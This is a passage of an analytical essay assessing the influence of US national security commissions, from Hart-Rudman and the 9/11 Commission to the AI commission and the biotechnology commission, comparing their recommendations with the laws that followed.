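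The commission reached consensus on the final report, and the ten members without ties to the cloud companies had no evident commercial reason to favor those companies. Their agreement counts against the cruder version of the charge. But several of them had spent their careers in or around the defense establishment, which also stood to gain from more spending on AI. Nobody on the commission represented the people whom military or police AI might harm, with the possible exception of Clyburn, who as a regulator had worked on access to communications.

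Some of the commission's advice also went against business interests. It recommended coordinating controls on chip exports with the Netherlands and Japan, as the Foundation for American Innovation noted. The United States imposed broad controls on sales to China in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan tightened theirs in 2023. American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment lost sales in a large market as a result. But security officials wanted the controls, so the case suggests that a strong agency can outweigh companies and does not rule out interests as the explanation.

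Four days after the commission closed, Schmidt announced a private successor body, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with Bajraktari as chief executive and Work on the board. A successor can continue to promote good ideas, as Solarium's has done, but it also lets a wealthy former chairman keep shaping policy without the open-records duties of a federal commission. Goldman (2025), a reporter for *Fortune*, described large AI companies and the Washington establishment as "fusing interests."

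### Secrecy and the lawsuit

EPIC's lawsuit over the commission's closed meetings also covered its records. In December 2019, six months before the ruling on meetings, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia denied the government's motion to dismiss the records claims. The two sides settled in July 2021.

The commission later listed openness among its guiding principles. In the preface to its final report, it cited five public plenary sessions lasting about 15 hours in total, more than 2,500 pages of released records and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. These numbers are respectable, but the commission did much of this under court order.

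The commission published its first recommendations in March 2020, four months before its first public meeting, so the ideas behind the 11 House amendments came from deliberations that outsiders could not watch. Three groups that study the risks of advanced AI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, submitted their comments in October, when both chambers already had their versions of the defense bill. GCRI, FLI and CHAI (2020) argued that AI systems will be safe and reliable only if the agencies using them are transparent and accountable. A commission that reports in stages needs to open its meetings from the start so that the public can take part before the first decisions are made.

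### The race with China

Schmidt told the House subcommittee, "We want America to win." In February 2021 he told the Armed Services Committee that the prospect of Chinese leadership in key technologies was a national crisis. This framing gave legislators in both parties a reason to support the commission and brought a slow-moving problem closer to the crisis that Tama's theory requires.

Critics thought it distorted the advice. Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, complained to WIRED that the recommendations favored deploying AI over constraining it and included no comprehensive privacy law or concrete rights for people harmed by AI. The Batch reported that others warned of an arms race like the one that left the United States and Russia with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. If each country speeds up because it expects the other to, both may have less time to test their weapons and end up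 with less reliable ones.

The commissioners had reason to worry about China, which had a national AI strategy and strong researchers, and which Schmidt judged to be only a year or two behind. He also argued that ethics was part of the competition, since the aim was to win in a way compatible with American values. But a competitor's progress can justify investment without showing which investments are wise. A legislator worried about falling behind will probably find it easier to support a hiring program than a testing requirement that might delay a weapon.

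### Persuasion or existing agreement

Bajraktari recalled in *Letter from the Executive Director* that he found "consensus among nearly all of our partners" that AI was powerful, that the country should invest more in it and that democratic principles should guide its use. If nearly all of them already agreed, the commission may have changed few minds.

One way to test the commission's influence is to check which proposals came first. In February 2020 the president's budget called for doubling nondefense AI research by 2022. A month later the commission recommended the same increase, but immediately. The commission's spokesperson credited the commission with the State Department's decision in January 2021 to create a bureau for cyberspace and new technologies, but the department had told Congress of its plan in June 2019, before the commission had made any recommendations. The Pentagon's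 ethical principles for AI, which the commission praised, came from the Defense Innovation Board, another advisory panel that Schmidt had chaired.

A commission's influence is better tested when its recommendations face opposition, as the Robb-Silberman Commission's did from the FBI. No similar opposition to NSCAI's hiring and training provisions has come to light. The provisions' sponsors had created the commission, the 2021 amendments passed without a recorded vote, and Inside Defense reported that lawmakers at a joint hearing in March 2021 signaled broad support for the commission's advice on talent.

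Much work remains after legislators agree on broad aims. A legislator may believe that the Pentagon needs more AI specialists without knowing that its aptitude test doesn't measure computational thinking or that its personnel staff can't judge a programmer's portfolio. Griffiths's group interviewed more than 150 experts to find such obstacles, and the staff then wrote the legal text to remove them. Comparing the drafts with the enacted provisions would show how much of that text Congress used, which would be evidence that the commission did useful work but not that it persuaded legislators.

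The Pentagon's replies under section 247 are probably the most promising evidence. Researchers could compare them with the department's earlier budgets and plans to separate the recommendations it already intended to carry out from those it accepted only after the commission made them. If any recommendation in the second group took money or authority from a powerful office, it would be hard to explain under the interests view.

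## Commission or crisis: which caused the counterterrorism reforms?

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security 14 months after the September 11 attacks and the post of director of national intelligence about two years after that. Commissions had proposed both. Tama gives the commissions much of the credit, but a sceptic could answer that Congress was bound to reorganize some part of the government after nearly 3,000 deaths.

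Comparing how officials treated the same proposals before and after the attacks, and how two inquiries into the same attacks fared, helps separate the effects of the commissions from those of the crisis. Neither comparison fully separates them, but both are more informative than an average adoption rate.

### Three warnings before the attacks

Three commissions reported on terrorism in the two years before September 11. In June 2000, the Bremer Commission called for a more aggressive strategy and better information sharing between police and intelligence agencies. The Gilmore Commission studied terrorism involving weapons of mass destruction and reported every year from 1999 to 2003. It recommended a national office for combating terrorism inside the Executive Office of the President and a special committee of Congress to coordinate homeland security.

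Hart-Rudman had a much wider subject, the whole of national security. Its 14 members spent two and a half years and $10 million on the review, and only seven of their 50 recommendations concerned terrorism. One of the seven was to create a National Homeland Security Agency. Gary Hart told the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee that it would be built around the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The Customs Service, the Border Patrol and the Coast Guard would join it but remain distinct organizations. The commission also wanted each chamber of Congress to set up a single homeland security committee.

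The commission got little attention, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded*. After its first report, in 1999, Hart and the executive director, Charles Boyd, visited the editorial boards of three leading newspapers and got what Boyd called "some serious yawns." The final report came out 11 days after President Bush's inauguration. By then Bill Clinton and Newt Gingrich, who had initiated the commission, had left office. Hart and Rudman met the new secretaries of defense and state and the national security adviser but got no commitments. Bush and Vice President Cheney declined a briefing, according to Hastedt's review in the Holsti and colleagues roundtable. In May, Bush asked Cheney to study the terrorist threat, but Cheney's task force had barely begun work by September.

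Congress was a little more receptive. In April 2001 Senators Jon Kyl and Dianne Feinstein held a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on a commission's advice about terrorism. It was their third such hearing in about a year, each on a different commission, and no other subcommittee members came. Both senators accepted the warning but doubted that Congress would support a major reorganization. Kyl said the two of them would work over the next few months to combine the commissions' proposals. They might eventually have produced a modest bill, so eight months of inaction does not prove that the report would have led to nothing.

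### How the agency became a department

Lieberman's Senate Governmental Affairs Committee heard from Hart and Rudman on September 21, 2001, and reprinted their reports in the hearing record, *Responding to Homeland Threats* (2001). On October 11, Lieberman and Senator Arlen Specter introduced a bill for a new department, which Lieberman said was "based largely on the commission's recommendation," according to a statement on the committee's website.

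Three days earlier, Bush had created an Office of Homeland Security in the White House by executive order, under Tom Ridge, a former governor of Pennsylvania. The administration preferred this to a department and declined to send a witness to Lieberman's hearing, according to Government Executive's *Lawmakers may combine efforts to create homeland security agency* (2001). A White House coordinator was closer to the Gilmore Commission's idea than to Hart-Rudman's, although no statute established Ridge's position and he did not control any agency's budget.

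The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2003) recounts how Ridge's office soon ran into trouble. Other officials resisted his plan to consolidate the border agencies, and the Pentagon suspended air patrols over New York without consulting him. When Ridge refused to testify to Congress because he was a presidential adviser, a House subcommittee chairman threatened the White House's funding.

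On May 22, 2002, Lieberman's committee approved an expanded bill. Every Republican member voted no, Government Executive's *Panel casts partisan vote for homeland security department* (2002) reported. But Ridge and three other senior officials had been secretly drafting a plan for a department since April 23, and Bush announced the plan on June 6. Specter later told the Senate that the president had not wanted a department but "now has acceded," according to the Congressional Record.

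Bush's version was much larger than the commission's.

| Version | What it would bring together |
|---|---|
| Hart-Rudman, January 2001 | FEMA, the Customs Service, the Border Patrol and the Coast Guard |
| Lieberman's bill, May 2002 | About eight main organizations, plus a separate White House office for combating terrorism |
| Bush's bill, June 2002 | About two dozen main organizations |
| The law, November 2002 | Some 22 organizations, and no separate counterterrorism office |

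The additions extended the department's work well beyond border security and disaster relief. Bush's plan gave it control of the Energy Department's nuclear search team and the national stockpile of medicines, according to Government Executive's *Full text of White House proposal for Homeland Security Department* (2002). One senator recalls in Vote Smart's *Intelligence Committee Reorganization* that nearly every agency due to join the department told Congress it couldn't. The bill then stalled for months over the rights of the department's workers. After Republicans won the Senate in November, the House passed it by 299 to 121 and the Senate by 90 to 9. The law let the president exempt workers from some civil service and union rules, as he had demanded.

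A congressional aide told Tama, "If the commission hadn't existed, the department wouldn't exist." This is plausible for Lieberman, who took the idea from the commission's report. It explains Bush's decision less well. He resisted the proposal for eight months after the attacks, even though they had made the commissioners famous, and changed his mind when his own arrangement was failing and a rival bill was advancing. Ridge had wanted to merge border agencies, so some consolidation would probably have happened without Hart-Rudman, but a cabinet department within 14 months is harder to imagine without a detailed proposal already in print.

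The attacks also made the Gilmore Commission look prescient, but its main proposal still did not become law, so a crisis evidently doesn't get every commission proposal enacted. Lieberman's bill included a White House office for combating terrorism, taken from an earlier bill by Senator Bob Graham. Bush did not want another Senate-confirmed official, and Specter argued that the new secretary could do the work.

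### The Joint Inquiry

In 2002, the House and Senate intelligence committees jointly ran Congress's first investigation of the attacks. It was not a commission, because it had no private citizens as members. That December, the committees' main recommendation was to create a powerful director of national intelligence.

At almost the same time, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, privately gave Bush similar advice, recommending both a director of national intelligence and a national counterterrorism center. One of the main drafters was Philip Zelikow, a historian who became the 9/11 Commission's executive director a few weeks later. Zelikow (2012), in *The Evolution of Intelligence Reform, 2002–2004*, recalls that Bush adopted a version of the center and put off the rest. In January 2003 the president announced a Terrorist Threat Integration Center,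 which competed with the CIA's own counterterrorism unit for scarce experts.

By early 2003, the country had suffered the attacks, Congress had a public proposal for a national intelligence director, and the president had a private one. Yet neither proposal led to action for another year and a half, which is strong evidence that the crisis alone was not enough to bring about the reform.

Dahl attributes the Joint Inquiry's weakness to its harsh dissents and to the lack of public support for its proposals. The 9/11 Commission was unanimous and campaigned for its advice long after it closed. But the two inquiries also differed in other ways. The Joint Inquiry covered only the intelligence agencies, had little access to policy documents, and reported while the administration was setting up a new department and preparing for war in Iraq. The comparison therefore suggests that dissent reduced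 the Joint Inquiry's influence, but can't establish by how much.

### The commission nobody in power wanted

The White House at first opposed an independent commission on the attacks, but relatives of the victims lobbied hard for one. In July 2002 the House approved a panel limited to intelligence, and in September the administration dropped its opposition. Lieberman and Senator John McCain then proposed a ten-member commission with a much broader scope, as Government Technology reported at the time. Congress created the 9/11 Commission that November. Thomas Kean, a Republican and former governor of New Jersey, chaired it, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman, was vice chair.

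The dispute over the president's daily intelligence briefs was one of several between the commission and the administration. The commission still conducted about 1,200 interviews and visited ten countries in almost 20 months.

The 9/11 Commission's ideas about intelligence came largely from earlier studies that had failed to bring about reform. Kevin Scheid, who headed the commission's staff team on managing the intelligence agencies, had led the staff of Brent Scowcroft's 2001 study for the White House. Commissioner Jamie Gorelick had been on Scowcroft's outside panel. Commissioner Tim Roemer, the loudest advocate of a national intelligence director, had served on Congress's Joint Inquiry.

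Zelikow was less enthusiastic. His June 2004 outline for the commissioners put the counterterrorism center first and would only have strengthened the existing director of central intelligence, but the commissioners insisted on a new post. John Lehman, a former navy secretary and a friend of Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, drafted a version and revised it with Rumsfeld's intelligence chief, Stephen Cambone. Lehman hoped the Pentagon would accept a director who worked in the White House with a small staff. Consulting the Pentagon early was sensible, since most commissions wait for opponents to object after publication, but Rumsfeld still fought the proposal.

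Zelikow is not a neutral witness, because he had promoted a counterterrorism center since 1998 and in 2002 had helped Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, with a statement of the administration's security policy. But his account often describes cases where his advice was not followed, which makes it more believable on those points.

The ten commissioners disagreed often but published no dissents. When Attorney General John Ashcroft blamed Gorelick, who had served in the Clinton administration, for failed counterterrorism policies, the Republican members were especially quick to defend her. One of them, Slade Gorton, said that by then the members' ties to each other mattered more than their outside ties. The commissioners also declined to blame either Clinton or Bush, according to American City & County's *More F's Than A's*. That presumably made it easier for members of both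 parties to sign the report.

### From July to December 2004

The commission's report, published on July 22, 2004, became a national bestseller. Experienced observers did not expect quick results. The Heritage Foundation's *Bumpy Road to Better Security* (2004), published the next day, warned that Washington already had at least five competing sets of recommendations, that Congress had as few as 18 working days before the election, and that the Defense Department would resist.

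Eleven days after the report came out, Bush endorsed creating the position of national intelligence director, though he did not accept the whole plan. The administration considered moving the large technical agencies, such as the National Security Agency, out of the Pentagon, but Bush decided that this was too disruptive in wartime. Rumsfeld reprimanded two agency heads for being open to the idea.

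Bush also refused to publish the total intelligence budget, which Zelikow considers one of the decisions that most weakened the reform. Congress hid intelligence money inside the defense budget, so the legislators who controlled defense spending also controlled intelligence spending. A public total would have allowed a separate intelligence budget, controlled by different people.

The commission wanted to place the director in the White House. Democrats would not accept this, because many of them blamed White House pressure for the mistaken intelligence on Iraqi weapons. Even Hamilton soon backed away from the idea. Rumsfeld wrote to Bush repeatedly to defend his control of the agencies' budgets. Bush mostly overruled him, but at the last minute a lawyer in Cheney's office added a clause protecting the existing powers of cabinet secretaries.

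The commission's main allies in Congress were Senators Susan Collins, Lieberman and McCain. Most House Republicans opposed the bill. Duncan Hunter, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, argued that it could endanger intelligence support for troops in the field. On October 23, with negotiations deadlocked, Zelikow urged the bill's supporters to accept the best deal they could get before the election, because he expected the commission's influence to fade afterward. House opponents seized on his message, and it infuriated Collins and Representative Jane Harman, who refused to compromise. The bill was close to failing in November when Bush, newly reelected, made it his top legislative priority. It became law in December.

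The timing suggests that the shock of the attacks was not enough to produce this law. Congress did not pass it in 2002, when the shock was strongest. The president ignored the idea for about 20 months, then adopted it within two weeks of the commission's report. Falkenrath (2005), in *9/11 Commission*, calls the law "a direct consequence" of the commission's work, although he had served in the Bush White House and was otherwise critical of the former commissioners.

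The presidential election and the Iraq intelligence failure also helped. Neither party wanted to campaign against a popular report on terrorism, and the failure to find the expected weapons in Iraq gave officials a second reason to doubt how the agencies were run. According to Zelikow's summary of her memoir, Rice credits the commission, the concerns about Iraq and the advisory board's earlier work. The commission is probably why Congress acted in 2004, but it had much less control over what Congress passed.

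### What the law left out

The 9/11 Commission set out its plan in *How to Do It?*, the last chapter of its report. The commissioners argued that anyone running an organization needs control of its money, senior appointments and information systems, and that under the old system the director of central intelligence controlled none of these outside the CIA.

| Subject | The commission's proposal | The 2004 law |
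|---|---|---|
| Location | The Executive Office of the President | A separate office outside the White House |
| Money | Receive the intelligence appropriation and move funds between agencies | More budget authority than before, but the money stayed inside the defense budget |
| Appointments | Choose nominees to lead the main agencies | The defense secretary still proposed the heads of Pentagon agencies, with the director's consent |
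| The CIA | Its head would serve as one of the director's deputies | Its head reports to the director, who has no direct control of the agency |
| Counterterrorism center | Plan joint operations and approve key appointments in other agencies | A vaguer planning role |
| Total intelligence budget | Public | Secret |

Johnson judges that Congress stripped the director of meaningful powers over budgets and personnel. This is a little too harsh, since the director did gain some power over both, but the protective clause did real damage. Neary (2010), who worked in the director's office, writes in *Intelligence Reform, 2001–2009* that agencies could stall an initiative by claiming it infringed on their cabinet secretary's authority. Bush did not restrict the practice until July 2008. CIA staff would also take Neary aside after his presentations to tell him that their agency didn't work for the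 director.

Zelikow had warned senators of this outcome in 2004. He testified that a director outside the White House would need powers at least as strong as those the commission had proposed, or the new office would be a "fifth wheel" and make matters worse. In 2002, the president's advisory board had similarly said that if Bush was unwilling to give a director real authority over the agencies, it preferred no director at all. Counting the law as an adopted recommendation overlooks that some of the post's designers thought a weak version could be worse than nothing.

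The commission's recommendations for Congress itself led to the least change. Like Hart-Rudman, the commission wanted one homeland security committee in each chamber. It also wanted intelligence committees with more power over spending. Both chambers named a homeland security committee but left much of the subject with other committees. A senator quoted by Vote Smart called the Senate's version "a shell game." By 2011–13, more than 100 committees and subcommittees claimed some authority over the Department of Homeland Security, more than when Congress created it, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Committee chairs would not give up jurisdiction even after the deadliest terrorist attack in American history and a bestselling report, so the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's later failure on the same question isn't surprising.

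### The 2005 report card

After the commission closed in August 2004, its members raised private money for a successor body, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project. Kean and Hamilton ran it from a Washington office until the end of 2005, with what Government Executive's *Bureaucracy hinders 9/11 commission recommendations* (2006) calls "a tiny staff." On December 5 of that year, they graded the government on all 41 recommendations. The project's *Final Report on 9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2005) gives these results.

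| Grade | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A− | 1 | Action against terrorist financing |
| B range | 12 | National intelligence director; National Counterterrorism Center; homeland security committees |
| C range | 9 | An FBI national security workforce; explosives detection at airports |
| D | 12 | Government-wide information sharing; congressional oversight of intelligence; civil liberties board |
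| F | 5 | Risk-based homeland security grants; radio spectrum for emergency workers; a public intelligence budget |
| Incomplete | 2 | Reform of the CIA; a strategy on terrorist travel |

The commission with the highest influence rating in Tama's study gave the government a D or an F on 17 of the commission's own 41 proposals. The government also got a better grade for creating an office than for the work that office was meant to do. It received a B for the new director, largely because the "framework" was in place, but a D for information sharing, which the director was supposed to improve.

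Falkenrath considered the report card superficial. The former commissioners no longer had subpoenas or access to secret files, and they published no evidence for most of their grades. He asked whether they were measuring the government's progress or its "fealty to their recommendations." His objection is strongest on subjects like the FBI's internal reforms or policy toward Saudi Arabia, where a single letter grade can't mean much. It is weaker where anyone could check the facts. For example, Congress had not changed the formula for homeland security grants, and the civil liberties board had no staff and had held no meetings.

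### Critics of the reforms themselves

A commission can be influential and still give bad advice. According to Dahl's summary, Paul Pillar, a former senior CIA analyst, argues that the 9/11 Commission's work was flawed and politicized and served mainly to blame the intelligence agencies. Pillar wrote, not as praise, that the commission had risen to the top of a class of panels whose reports usually serve as "little more than doorstops." John Brennan, who had run the counterterrorism center, wrote in November 2005 that efforts to transform the agencies were hurting national security.

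Some CIA officials believed that Zelikow had planned the new director's post from the start, because he had told them in January 2003 that such a post was coming. Zelikow replies that he was describing the political mood and that his own preferences were more complicated. The outline he wrote in June 2004 supports his account.

The more important question is whether the reforms fit the failures the commission found. The counterterrorism center fits well. In January 2000 American agencies tracked future hijackers to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur and then lost them, and the commission concluded that nobody had been in charge of the case. A center that plans operations across agencies responds directly to that failure. A national intelligence director is a less direct response. Zelikow himself quotes the historian Ernest May's remark that Washington "teems with solutions in search of problems,"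 and the idea of a director long predated the attacks and arose from a struggle between the CIA and the Pentagon.

The same doubt applies to homeland security. After the attacks, Rudman said that even if the government had immediately adopted everything his commission proposed, "it probably wouldn't have made a difference."

Eight years after the law passed, Zelikow thought the center had been an important innovation and that the reforms had joined foreign and domestic intelligence in a way that mattered. He thought the management of the agencies as a whole had improved somewhat, but less than reformers had hoped. Neary, however, called the agencies "fundamentally unreformed."

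Early on, Zegart criticized the reforms for not going far enough, which was nearly the opposite of Pillar's complaint. She would have objected less if Congress had given the director every power the commission asked for, while Pillar would probably have objected more.

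## Do early warnings pay off later? Biodefense and biotechnology

The Hart-Rudman Commission's plan for a homeland security agency became useful only after the kind of attack the commission had warned about. If that is the usual pattern, a commission that reports in quiet times can still succeed, because officials will turn to its plan in an emergency. Biodefense is a good test of this idea. Two panels of prominent former officials, one in 2008 and one in 2015, said the United States was badly prepared for a biological attack or an epidemic, and COVID-19 reached the country in 2020.

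A third body, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), reported in 2025. No disaster has tested its advice, but it got proposals into law much faster than either of the others.

### A forecast for 2013

Congress created the Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism in 2007, in a law that also enacted some of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations that had not yet been adopted. Former senators Bob Graham of Florida and Jim Talent of Missouri led its nine members, who included Tim Roemer of the 9/11 Commission. Their report, *World at Risk*, published in December 2008, predicted that unless governments acted decisively and urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The commissioners thought a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear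 one.

No such attack happened. In April 2013 someone mailed letters containing ricin, a plant toxin, to President Obama and a senator, but nobody died. The sarin that killed hundreds of people near Damascus that August came from Syrian government forces, not terrorists.

One missed forecast is weak evidence about a forecaster. Suppose the commissioners meant a 60% chance of an attack within five years, while a sceptic said 5%. The chance of no attack was then 40% by the commissioners' estimate and 95% by the sceptic's, so the outcome favors the sceptic by about 2.4 to one. That should lower confidence in the commission's judgment somewhat. The word "unless" in the forecast doesn't excuse the miss, because the commission itself concluded that the United States had not acted decisively.

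It said so in a January 2010 report card. Three of the 17 grades were Fs, for the ability to respond quickly to a biological attack, for congressional oversight and for recruiting national security experts. The commissioners pointed to the 2009 flu pandemic, in which most of the vaccine arrived too late for the autumn wave despite months of warning.

Some of the commission's advice led to action. Obama appointed a White House coordinator for weapons of mass destruction, as the commission had asked, although the 2007 law had already provided for one. His administration issued a strategy on biological threats in November 2009. In his State of the Union address the day after the report card came out, he announced an initiative to respond faster to bioterrorism and infectious disease, though his staff must have been preparing it already. Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins wrote a bill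 based on the commission's work, and their committee approved it, but it never became law.

The date in the forecast probably helped the commission get attention in 2008, but it also limited how long the warning would apply. The commission's less dramatic point, that the country made vaccines and organized medical care too slowly for a large outbreak, also applied to natural epidemics and was still true in 2020.

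### A private panel on biodefense

Lieberman left the Senate in 2013. The following year he and Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, became co-chairs of the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, which later renamed itself the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. Private donors paid for it, and the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, sponsored it. It isn't a commission in the strict sense, since no law or executive order created it. Its members were former officials and legislators, including Tom Daschle, a former Senate Democratic leader, and Donna Shalala, a former health secretary.

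The panel's *National Blueprint for Biodefense*, published in October 2015, made 33 recommendations with 87 action items. The first few concerned who was in charge. Many departments shared responsibility for biological threats, and no official below the president could settle their disputes or move money between them. The panel wanted the vice president to take on that role because the vice president outranks every department head and can reach the president directly.

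| Recommendation of 2015 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Put the vice president in charge of biodefense | Not adopted as a permanent arrangement |
| Write a single national biodefense strategy | Congress required one in December 2016, and the White House issued it in September 2018 |
| Combine the agencies' biodefense budgets | Agencies still make separate requests |
| Agree on a common agenda among congressional committees | Many committees still divide the subject |

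The panel's clearest success is the biodefense strategy it recommended. Fourteen months after the report, the NDAA for fiscal year 2017 required the secretaries of defense, health, homeland security and agriculture to write one together. This request was easier to meet because writing a document cost little and didn't take authority away from anyone.

President Trump's administration issued the strategy well after the legal deadline and put the health secretary in charge of the steering committee that would carry it out. The panel had wanted to avoid an arrangement like this because one department head can't give orders to another. A few months earlier John Bolton, who also abolished the post of White House cybersecurity coordinator, had folded the National Security Council's office for global health and biodefense into a larger one.

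The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the strategy in February 2020. It found that agencies had no clear process for making joint decisions and no settled way to decide how to use their combined resources. The panel had described essentially the same gaps in leadership and budgeting more than four years earlier. Three weeks after the review, the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic.

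### COVID-19 as a test of the advice

The country therefore had a strategy in place when the pandemic began, one that Congress had demanded on the panel's advice, but the administration didn't use the strategy's steering committee to run its response. It set up a new task force under the health secretary in late January 2020, and a month later Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge. The panel's first recommendation had also been to put the vice president in charge, but it wanted him to spend years preparing agencies for an outbreak rather than take over during one. There is no good evidence that the panel's report prompted Trump's choice.

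The panel's plan also might not have prevented the worst. More than a million Americans died of COVID-19, many of them because of decisions about testing, masks and vaccination that aren't determined by how the government is organized. Pence's appointment shows at least that senior leadership wasn't enough without earlier preparation. In August 2021 the Government Accountability Office reported that exercises and real emergencies over the previous decade had already exposed many of the weaknesses that the pandemic revealed.

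In March 2021, the panel reviewed its own advice and judged that the government had completed only a handful of the 87 action items, though it had made partial progress on most. The panel had an interest in showing that its work remained unfinished, and it used a strict standard that didn't count half-completed items as complete.

The pandemic should have given the panel its best chance, since the danger was obvious, the proposals were in print, and a new president wanted to act. In January 2021 the panel proposed an "Apollo Program for Biodefense" costing $10 billion a year for ten years. That September the Biden administration asked for about $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for future pandemics, also comparing the effort to the Apollo moon program. Congress never funded the plan. Legislators had already spent trillions of dollars on the immediate emergency, and by then the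 two parties disagreed bitterly about how the government had handled it.

Leadership of biodefense changed somewhat more. Biden's revised biodefense strategy of October 2022 moved coordination to the White House, and that December Congress created a permanent pandemic office there, which later had almost no staff. These changes gave the panel part of what it had sought in 2015, but the office was under the president rather than the vice president and had no control over agency budgets.

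Congress also declined to create a commission on the pandemic. Senators Patty Murray and Richard Burr had included an independent inquiry in the bill that established the new office, but the final version left it out. Philip Zelikow, formerly of the 9/11 Commission, had been leading a private group to prepare for such a commission. The group's members published their own findings in a book in 2023.

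Recent studies suggest that much of the earlier advice has still not been carried out. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats COVID-19 as a "stress test" that exposed failures in US biological monitoring, and discusses how to finance and govern a better system. Sherwood-Randall was Biden's homeland security adviser, so she knows the obstacles firsthand, but she is also assessing a system she helped run. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) is blunter, calling the government's biosecurity arrangements "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threats.

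Hart-Rudman's plan fared much better after September 11 than the biodefense panel's did after the pandemic. One reason may be that Hart-Rudman proposed a single agency, which a senator could put in a bill within weeks, while the panel's 87 items involved many departments and years of spending. Another possible reason is that September 11 initially brought the parties together, while the pandemic soon divided them. The panel's experience therefore fits Tama's view that commissions struggle with subjects on which the parties are already fighting. It gives less support to the idea that governments will eventually adopt the proposals of those who correctly warned of a disaster.

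### A commission that could write its own bills

NSCEB started with advantages that the private panel lacked. Congress created it in the 2021 defense bill. Its founding statute, reproduced in U.S. Congress' *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023), let the leaders of committees such as Senate Armed Services choose the members. Those committees would later decide whether its proposals entered the defense bill.

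NSCEB had 12 seats, 11 of them filled by 2026. Unlike the AI commission, it included serving legislators: Senators Todd Young, the Republican chair, and Alex Padilla, a Democrat, and Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna. The other seven commissioners were business leaders, academics and former officials. Congress placed the commission in the legislative branch, which the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover, so a records lawsuit like the one EPIC won against the AI commission would have had little chance.

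Like the AI commission, NSCEB published some proposals early. In May 2024 it gave Congress a first set, and four provisions based on them became law that December in the NDAA for fiscal year 2025. As listed in NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024), they required:

- an annual Pentagon plan, or "roadmap," for biotechnology
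- a secure setting in which the Pentagon and companies could try out combinations of AI and biotechnology
- a rapid intelligence assessment of China's biotechnology
- an intelligence strategy for identifying biotechnology threats, especially in supply chains

Three of the four were requests for officials to write something. They were modest, but they gave the commission a record of success four months before its main report.

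That report appeared on April 8, 2025, after the commission had consulted more than 1,800 people, according to the Pandora Report (2025), a biodefense newsletter. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) summarizes the commission's 49 recommendations. The first priority was a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House. Others included simpler regulation, protection of American biological data from China, more worker training, and tools to prevent accidents and misuse. The commission asked for at least $15 billion over five years. It warned that China had made biotechnology a priority for 20 years and that the United States had only three years to act.

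The next day the commission's four legislators introduced a bill to establish the White House office. The commission then spent the rest of 2025 lobbying for its report. NSCEB counted 312 meetings on Capitol Hill that year and visits to 18 states. Most commissions have closed or are closing by this stage. NSCEB's original statute would have let it run until October 2026, 18 months after its final report. The *BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act*, a bill in Congress, proposed December 31, 2026 instead, and that is now its closing date. The extra months matter because Congress usually finishes the NDAA in December.

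The commission made its most substantial gains in the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025. *Biotech policy is getting attention on the Hill* (2025), an article by a University of Virginia researcher, describes the final text's biotechnology section. The section gave the Pentagon a senior official for biotechnology and a Biotechnology Management Office, and let it use research money to help design and build manufacturing plants. Other provisions covered storing biological data for use with AI, ethical development, and dealings with suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. The article cautions that the practical effect would depend on appropriations.

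The commission wasn't solely responsible for all of this. The restrictions on suppliers, for example, resemble the BIOSECURE Act, a bill aimed at Chinese biotechnology companies that other legislators had introduced in early 2024. The commission endorsed that bill in May 2024, and the House passed it in September. The commission's support may have helped a proposal that was already popular.

### Thirty-six recommendations are not 36 laws

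In its monthly newsletter of June 1, 2026, the commission reported that 36 of its 49 recommendations (73%) had "seen bipartisan legislative action in either the House or the Senate" (NSCEB, 2026). That count can include proposals that never reach a vote in the other chamber. The newsletter separately counted 26 provisions that had become law "either in full or in part."

The count for August 1, in the September newsletter from NSCEB (2026), makes the difference clearer.

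| Measure | June 1, 2026 | August 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations with legislative action in either chamber | 36 | 40 |
| Separate bipartisan bills introduced | 29 | 32 |
| Provisions signed into law, in full or part | 26 | 26 |

The number of recommendations with "legislative action" rose by four in two months, but no additional provisions became law. The newsletters don't define the term further, but it probably includes the introduction of a bill or a committee's approval. If so, one new bill can add several recommendations to the total. On August 27, for example, a Republican and a Democrat introduced a House bill on biotechnology manufacturing that matches two of the commission's recommendations.

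The counts also use different units. In its review of 2025, NSCEB's *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026) reported legislative action on 32 provisions, 21 of which had become law. The later figure of 36 counts recommendations, so the difference of four does not measure growth. The number of enacted provisions did rise from 21 to 26 between January and June. No new NDAA passed in those months, so the additional five must have come from other laws or from a recount.

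Agencies can legally decline to follow report language, the written instructions that accompany a spending bill, though they usually comply to keep the committee's goodwill. The July newsletter is therefore wrong to say that report language "is given the weight of law once the bill passes out of ..."

According to the September newsletter, the 26 provisions enacted within 16 months of NSCEB's main report reflect 25 different recommendations, or 51% of the total. That is close to the share of about half that Tama and Kirchhoff told the AI commission to expect. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but NSCEB's record looks respectable rather than extraordinary. Some provisions may also reflect only part of a recommendation and leave out what the commission most wanted.

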